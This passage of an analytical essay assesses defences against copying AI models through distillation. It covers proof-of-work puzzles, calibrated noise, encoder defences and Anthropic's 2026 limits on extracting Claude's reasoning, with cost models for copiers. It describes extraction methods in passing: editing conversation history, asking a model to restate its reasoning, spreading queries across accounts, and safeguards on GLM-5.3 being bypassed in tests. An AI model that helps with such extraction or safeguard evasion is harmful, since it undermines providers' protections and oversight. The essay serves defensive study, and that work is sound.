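In the scheme that Dziedzic and colleagues propose, the provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the answer to each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data, and the query has a low privacy cost. If they disagree, the answer reveals more about the data. This measure of leakage comes from differential privacy, which studies how much a system's outputs reveal about individual training examples.

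The provider adds up each customer's privacy cost and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. It then sets the puzzle's solving time from the difference, x:

f(x) = a^x

The provider chooses a. In the experiments it was 1.0075, so small differences added little work and large ones added a great deal.

To set the puzzle, the provider sends a string of characters, and the customer looks for a suffix to add to it. A hash function turns the combined string into an unpredictable number, which must start with k zeros in binary. Finding a suffix takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The provider checks the solution with a single calculation, then releases the model's answer unchanged.

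### What the experiments found

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme against eight attacks on classifiers for four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects). The table shows some of the results. The last column converts the added time into money at $1 a day, Laurie and Clayton's upper estimate of the daily cost of running a PC in 2004, including electricity and an internet connection.

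| Classifier and queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy | Cost of added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary images | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% | Under 1 cent |
| Digits, unrelated photos | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% | 25 cents |
| Digits, artificial images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% | $3 |
| Objects, ordinary images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% | Under 1 cent |
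| Objects, ordinary images, best attack | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% | Under 1 cent |
| Objects, photos of other objects | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% | 99 cents |
| Objects, artificial images | 20 million | 89 hours | 820 hours | 87.2% | $30 |

The paper's headline claim is that puzzles multiply a copier's effort by up to 100 and an ordinary user's by up to 2, but its detailed results vary more. Ordinary users' time rose by only 3% to 23%. Copiers who sent images from a different data set mostly needed 40 to 290 times as long. Those who generated artificial images needed only 5 to 19 times as long, partly because they were already spending hours on millions of queries.

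### What the extra work costs

The largest of these increases made copying the digit classifier with unrelated photos take 289 times as long, but the added computing cost only 25 cents. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the 10,000 queries would have cost $5, so the puzzles would have raised the bill by 5%. For the 20 million artificial images, they would have added $30 to a bill of $10,000. The multiples are large because the classifiers answered most queries in milliseconds, so a puzzle of two or three seconds is long by comparison.

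The rate of $1 a day is old, and the researchers used a more powerful server than a 2004 PC. But the puzzle doesn't need the server's graphics cards, so the rate is probably still about right for an ordinary processor.

Even small projects using current language models run up API bills larger than the 99 cents that puzzles added to the cost of copying the object classifier with 30,000 photos. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks that recover secrets from a model's answers, puts the cost of all the queries for one attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $7.26, about seven times as much, based on August list prices.

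Proof of work looks weaker against the hypothetical copier, which pays 4.5 cents per exchange. At three seconds per puzzle, its 1.33 million exchanges would require about $46 of computing, on top of a $60,000 token bill. Suppose an answer takes a minute to write and the provider sets a harder puzzle that stretches this to 100 minutes for the copier. The added 99 minutes of computing would cost about 7 cents, raising the price of an exchange to 11.4 cents, 2.5 times the original. To stop this copier, the price per exchange would have to rise 76-fold, which would require a 3.4-day puzzle for every answer. An honest customer whom the provider mistook for a copier would face the same wait.

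### What the result depends on

The scheme worked partly because the models were small. The digit classifier has about 431,000 parameters, so training 250 teachers is easy. Doing the same for a frontier language model would mean training dozens or hundreds of large models to measure leakage. Calculating the privacy cost also made labeling 64 images take 2 to 9 times as long. Simpler measures based on the classifier's own confidence added almost no time, but a copier who sees the confidence scores can estimate these measures too.

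The scheme also depends on copiers sending unusual queries. The best copy of the object classifier came from an attack called MixMatch, which sends ordinary images of the right kind and supplements the answers with unlabeled images. A copier using MixMatch faced about the same small increase as an honest user. The attack requires suitable images, which not every copier has. But the labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude have realistic prompts, since they can buy logs or collect requests from their own users.

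Copiers who know how the provider measures leakage can sometimes save time by choosing queries that score low. In one test with a different privacy measure, copying the house-number classifier with unrelated photos took 69 hours of querying and puzzles. A copier who knew each photo's exact leakage score and picked the lowest-scoring photos needed just over four minutes, and the copy's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 88.3%. This saved much less time on digits and objects, and a real copier would have to estimate the scores.

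Finally, the provider keeps a separate total for each account, so a copier can get easier puzzles by opening more accounts. If a copier's excess privacy cost on one account leads to a 100-second puzzle, spreading that excess over ten accounts gives each a puzzle of only 1.6 seconds, the tenth root of 100. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the copier still has to solve puzzles on every account, but this helps little if the puzzles are easy. They also suggest, as future work, setting each puzzle's difficulty by the individual query, whichever account sends it. This would remove the advantage of extra accounts, but an honest customer with an unusual question would also get a hard puzzle. Liu's approach of giving newcomers hard puzzles would make fresh accounts less useful to copiers, but honest new customers would have to solve those puzzles too.

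### How cheaper computing weakens the puzzle

When the price of computing halves, so does the cost of solving a puzzle. The provider can make up for this by requiring one more zero, which takes no extra work to check. But customers' computers don't all get faster at the same rate. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast PC of their time could take an hour or more on a handheld device. Puzzles that depend on memory speed rather than processor speed reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to about fourfold.

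A well-funded copier can also buy special-purpose hardware, as bitcoin miners did for a similar puzzle, and a copier who uses stolen computers pays almost nothing. In either case, harder puzzles would mostly burden honest customers.

The provider could avoid this problem by charging money for leakage, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) suggest in a blog post. A surcharge doesn't shrink when computers improve, and the provider keeps it. But customers would find their bills hard to predict, and a copier using a stolen API key would leave the key's owner to pay the surcharge. Another option in the post is to make customers prove they have waited. This saves energy, but a copier with thousands of accounts can wait on all of them at once.

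### *Caliber*: paying in extra queries

*Caliber*, published in August 2026, makes copiers send more queries instead of doing more computation. The provider adds random noise to the scores that some services return for each possible answer, but only for accounts it suspects.

The same amount of noise can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, so the provider measures it relative to S, the model's typical gap between its two highest scores. If σ² is the variance of the noise, its relative strength is v = σ²/S². A copier can ask the same question M times and average the scores, which reduces the strength to v/M. *Caliber* proves that no other way of combining the M responses does better in the worst case. To get the noise down to a usable level, v_use, the copier therefore needs

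M ≥ v / v_use

queries for each input. Reducing the noise to a sixteenth takes at least 16.

The researchers tested this on a classifier for 100 kinds of image, with enough noise to reduce its accuracy to three quarters of normal. A copy trained on one response per image scored 50.0%. With 4 responses per image it scored 56.9%, and with 16 it scored 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% reached without noise. The provider can also make the noise depend on the image, so that repeated queries return identical scores. Then 16 responses were no better than one, and the copier would have to send slightly altered versions of each image.

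The bound applies only to recovering the scores for a single input. A copier trains on thousands of inputs, and some of the noise cancels out across them. In the main experiment, the noise lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, while the copies still scored between 49.3% and 51.5%. So an honest customer flagged by mistake would get less accurate answers than the copier's model gives.

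*Caliber* also covers language models, but only on multiple-choice questions, where each answer letter gets a score. Researchers trained three small models on a larger model's scores for 12,042 questions. Without noise, the small models gained 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. At the three-quarters setting, the first still gained 2.3 points, but the other two did slightly worse than before.

If a similar defence made the hypothetical copier buy every exchange 16 times, its token bill would be $960,000 and its break-even multiplier would fall from 76 to just under 5. This cost depends on what the copier pays for tokens, not on the price of computing. If the copier paid a reseller a tenth of the list price instead of half, the bill would be $192,000 and the multiplier would be about 24.

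However, the defence doesn't extend to ordinary chatbot answers. A model writes each token based on the ones before it, so errors from the noise could accumulate, and *Caliber* leaves free-form text to future work. Copiers can also train on the written answer without the scores. A provider that returns only labels could use noise to change some of them, but its customers would then get wrong labels.

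### Attempts on more general models

Nobody seems to have published a test of calibrated puzzles on a model that writes text. The closest attempt concerns encoders, which turn images or text into lists of numbers for customers to use in their own systems. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind the puzzle scheme, concluded that calibrating it for encoders would be hard. Encoders, like chatbots, have so many uses that almost any query could be legitimate, and neither produces class labels for teachers to vote on.

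*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) instead measured how much of an encoder's range of outputs each customer had seen. Customers with one task saw a small part of that range, while copiers saw much more and received increasingly noisy outputs. On a test of object recognition, a copy made with 100,000 queries scored 12%, compared with 68% without the defence. The defence barely affected honest customers' results. The provider also scrambled the outputs differently for each account, so copiers had trouble combining outputs from several accounts.

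That protection against multiple accounts wouldn't work for written answers, because every customer has to be able to read them. Measuring the range of outputs could also single out the wrong customers, because Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's coding and tool use, while an honest company running a general assistant would ask about many different subjects.

Defences designed for text models usually work differently. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) divides them into watermarks, which help a provider recognize a copy afterwards, and methods that make answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the model chooses its words, and *DOGe* (2025) retrains only the model's final layer to produce text that misleads a copy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) alters the style of the answers.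 None of these methods makes a query more expensive, but a copier may get less from each answer it buys.

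## The 2026 restrictions on harvesting Claude's reasoning

Anthropic now uses defences that reduce what a copier gets from each request. On October 12, 2026, it announced that new restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". In the cost model, a fall of that size can act like a 10- to 100-fold price rise that only copiers pay. The hypothetical copier gives up at 76-fold, so whether the restrictions would deter it depends on where in the range the true figure lies and whether it can manage without the reasoning.

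### What the reasoning is worth to a copier

Customers normally see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so those trying to copy the model have tried to obtain the full reasoning. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its completed answers, and that Moonshot had later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic could detect some of these requests, but it was still developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

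Anthropic has since measured how much worse a copied model performs when it is trained on summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. According to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8%.

How much protection those 8.6 points represent depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60%, the summaries still delivered more than half of the possible gain (11.8 of 20.4 points), but only about a sixth if it started at 70% (1.8 of 10.4). A copier with a weak model could therefore still gain a lot from summaries, while one close to the frontier would need the full text.

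### How the restrictions work

华尔街见闻 describes three layers of restrictions. One, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking", came with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and prevents API accounts created after August 31, 2026 from editing the conversation history. A program that uses Claude for a long task sends this history back with each request, and a copier who can edit it can keep trying variations until Claude reveals some of its reasoning. Another layer prevents older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. The third allows only the organization that requested a piece of Sonnet 5.5's reasoning to use it later.

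The ban on editing covers only new accounts, so most established developers can work as before. But accounts opened before September are now more useful to anyone trying to copy the model, and resellers that own such accounts could charge more for them.

Another layer is a two-stage classifier that screens for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and blocks or repairs them. It runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, including Fable 5 and 5.1, and has caught several new methods, such as requests for Claude to restate its earlier reasoning in a different form. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping make biological weapons.

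The error rate is plausible because the classifier only has to detect requests for hidden reasoning, which few honest customers need. The detectors discussed earlier have the harder task of telling whether a customer sending a million similar requests is a labeling firm or a rival laboratory.

The last layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

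A copier that uses a $200 subscription at an even pace gets only about $13 of use at API prices in two hours. If its account is banned at that point, it has paid about 15 times the list price. Using the allowance in a burst would get it more use before a ban, but would also make the account easier to spot.

### Lower yield as a price rise for copiers

If the yield in the cost formula falls tenfold, the copier has to send ten times as many requests to get the same training data. Its token bill rises tenfold, while honest customers pay the same as before.

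The hypothetical copier can spend up to $4.56 million on tokens before copying becomes unprofitable. The table shows what a million usable exchanges would cost if the copier paid in full for every request.

| How the copier buys access | Bill at the original yield | Yield falls 10-fold | Yield falls 100-fold | Price rise still needed after a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API at half the list price | $60,000 | $600,000 | $6 million | None |
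| Reseller at 10% of list price | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | 3.8-fold |
| $200 subscriptions | $5,600 | $56,000 | $560,000 | 8.1-fold |

A tenfold fall stops none of these copiers, and a hundredfold fall stops only the one that buys through the API. The other two still gain more than they spend because their tokens were so cheap to begin with. Restricting the reasoning and closing off cheap access therefore work much better together than either does alone.

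One advantage of lower yield over a higher price is that it forces the copier to send more traffic. After a hundredfold fall in yield, the copier needs 133 million exchanges instead of 1.33 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. If it uses subscriptions, it needs about 2,800 for a month instead of 28, and that many accounts are much harder to hide.

The comparison with a price rise holds only if the copier pays for blocked requests. Suppose the yield falls tenfold because the classifier blocks nine requests in ten. If blocked requests are free, as they were until late September, the copier's bill stays at $60,000. If Anthropic instead charges for the input and blocks the request before Claude writes anything, each blocked request costs the API buyer half a cent, and the bill doubles to $120,000. A hundredfold fall in yield would raise it to $720,000.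 Charging for blocked requests may therefore matter as much as the classifier itself.

### How much the measured fall proves

All these figures come from Anthropic, which calls them early evidence and had an interest in good news, since it filed its prospectus two weeks later. Anthropic can also only count the extraction it detects. If copiers found a method that its classifier missed, the measured total would fall even if actual extraction had not.

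The published figure is also a total of the reasoning tokens distillers obtained, not an average per request. The total falls when each request yields fewer tokens, but also when Anthropic closes distillers' accounts or they switch to other providers. If distillers halved their requests, a tenfold fall in the total would mean only a fivefold fall in tokens per request. If they doubled their requests to compensate, it would mean a 20-fold fall.

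A copier with a tenth of the tokens would not necessarily end up with a much worse model. In the Interconnects essay on the February campaigns, Lambert says the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A lab with no training pipeline for a particular skill can make huge gains in that skill from a quick round of distillation.

The largest campaigns may also have collected far more than they needed. At 1,000 to 2,000 output tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced 150 billion to 300 billion tokens. A tenth of that is 15 billion to 30 billion, still several times the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model. A hundredth, 1.5 billion to 3 billion, would fall short. Not all of Claude's output was reasoning, so the real margin was smaller, but a tenfold cut in tokens might have made little difference to Alibaba.

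A copier can also settle for summaries, which cost no more than they used to. It would pay extra for the full reasoning only up to the value it places on 8.6 more points on a coding test. A lab selling a coding model against close rivals might pay a great deal for those points. A lab that only wants a decent assistant would probably take the summaries, so the restrictions would make its copy worse but no more expensive.

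### What the restrictions cost honest customers

华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic acknowledges that some developers have to update existing software to work with preserved thinking, and that the classifier occasionally blocks legitimate requests, which customers still pay for.

The charges for wrongly blocked requests are small. Anthropic's average large customer spends $2.2 million a year, so paying in full for one wrongly blocked request in a thousand would cost it at most $2,200 a year. The interruptions could be a bigger problem, because agents make so many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent working through 100 steps would have nearly a one in ten chance of at least one false block.

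Errors are unlikely to be random, however. A tutoring company that asks Claude to explain every step, or an auditor who wants a full account of how it reached a conclusion, will probably trigger the classifier far more often than a firm that translates product descriptions. The error rate for such customers could be much higher than the 0.1% average. And because honest requests vastly outnumber copiers', even this low average could produce many false blocks in total.

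Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. All the campaigns it had counted by September used about as much, between 1.6 trillion and 10.7 trillion tokens, assuming 8,000 to 52,000 per exchange. Those campaigns were worth under 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue even at list price, so the lost income is minor. Anthropic's better argument is that doing nothing is the easiest course for any provider, because defences are expensive and copiers are paying customers.

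### Zhipu's switch to less protected models

According to Anthropic, when safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it judged less protected. Other copiers may respond to the restrictions in the same way. Anthropic's September report mentions only one case of misuse involving Fable or the related Mythos models, a distillation case.

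The other company may have been OpenAI, since the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Zhipu still had a capable model after giving up on Fable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

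It isn't clear how much GLM-5.3 owes to copying. Zhipu has its own researchers and reinforcement learning, and might have reached a similar level without any American model's answers. The account also comes from Anthropic, a competitor. The case is stronger evidence about how copiers choose their targets than about what they gain. It also doesn't test the restrictions announced in October, because Anthropic counted Zhipu's traffic in June and July, before preserved thinking existed.

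One of the models Zhipu moved to was Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, which isn't among the models that 华尔街见闻 names as having the new classifier. If a provider protects its newest model but keeps selling an older one with weaker protection, copiers can switch to the older, less capable model.

### When providers act separately

In the cost model, a second provider can lower A, the cost of getting the capability the next best way. Suppose a rival sells answers as useful as Claude's on the same terms. A then falls from $5 million to $500,000 for the hypothetical copier. If Anthropic cuts the yield tenfold, copying Claude costs $1.04 million, so the copier uses the rival instead and is no worse off.

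Anthropic's defence would have stopped anyone from training on Claude, but the copier would still have its model and could compete with Anthropic. If both providers cut the yield tenfold, the copier would pay $1.04 million with either one. If both cut it a hundredfold, copying through the API would cost $6.44 million and no longer be worthwhile. How well the capability is protected therefore depends on the least protected of several comparable models.

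Copiers are already set up to switch providers easily. The agencies say that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and use software that automatically moves to another route when one is blocked. But the companies also try to take the best features of each model, which limits how freely they can switch. A lab that wants something only Fable can do gains little from moving to a weaker model. A provider acting alone can therefore protect a capability while it is clearly ahead, but that may not be long, since new models arrive every few weeks.

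Each provider has some incentive to do too little about copying. A strong copy takes business from every American provider, but only the provider that installs a defence has to block requests and annoy developers. A provider that does less avoids those problems and also collects the copiers' fees. But no provider wants to become the place where copiers go, so each has some reason to keep up with the others. Anthropic has urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to adopt similar defences, warning that copiers will otherwise move to less protected models.

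OpenAI is also pursuing copiers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a February memo in which OpenAI told U.S. lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and was using disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences. On September 30, OpenAI published a report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

Providers can also share what they know about copiers. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and authorities. Shared indicators help each provider close accounts sooner, but they do less to address the difference Zhipu noticed in how well the models themselves were protected.

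### Altering answers instead of blocking them

The agencies advise subtly altering answers for suspected copiers, which risks misleading honest customers. But blocking, unlike alteration, immediately reveals to a copier that a route has closed, and the copier's software moves to the next one.

The effect of altering answers depends on whether the copier notices. Suppose the provider alters half of the answers it sends to the hypothetical copier. If the copier spots and discards them all, it must buy twice as many answers to get the same amount of usable data. That raises its bill from $60,000 to $120,000, far too little to stop it. If it spots none, its bill doesn't change, but half of its training data is faulty and the copy is worth less. Copying would then become unprofitable only if the alterations were damaging enough to cut the copy's value from $20 million to under $500,000.

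Such damage is hard to hide. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A copier that buys from several providers can also ask each the same question and compare the answers. An alteration too subtle to detect this way may not harm the copy much.

Harming copiers also conflicts with deterring them. Secretly altered answers can ruin a copier's training run, but they can't deter the copier from starting it. If a provider announces that it alters answers, some copiers may give up, but the rest will check more carefully. The agencies' advice is public, so copiers have had reason to expect altered answers since September, whether or not any provider is sending them.
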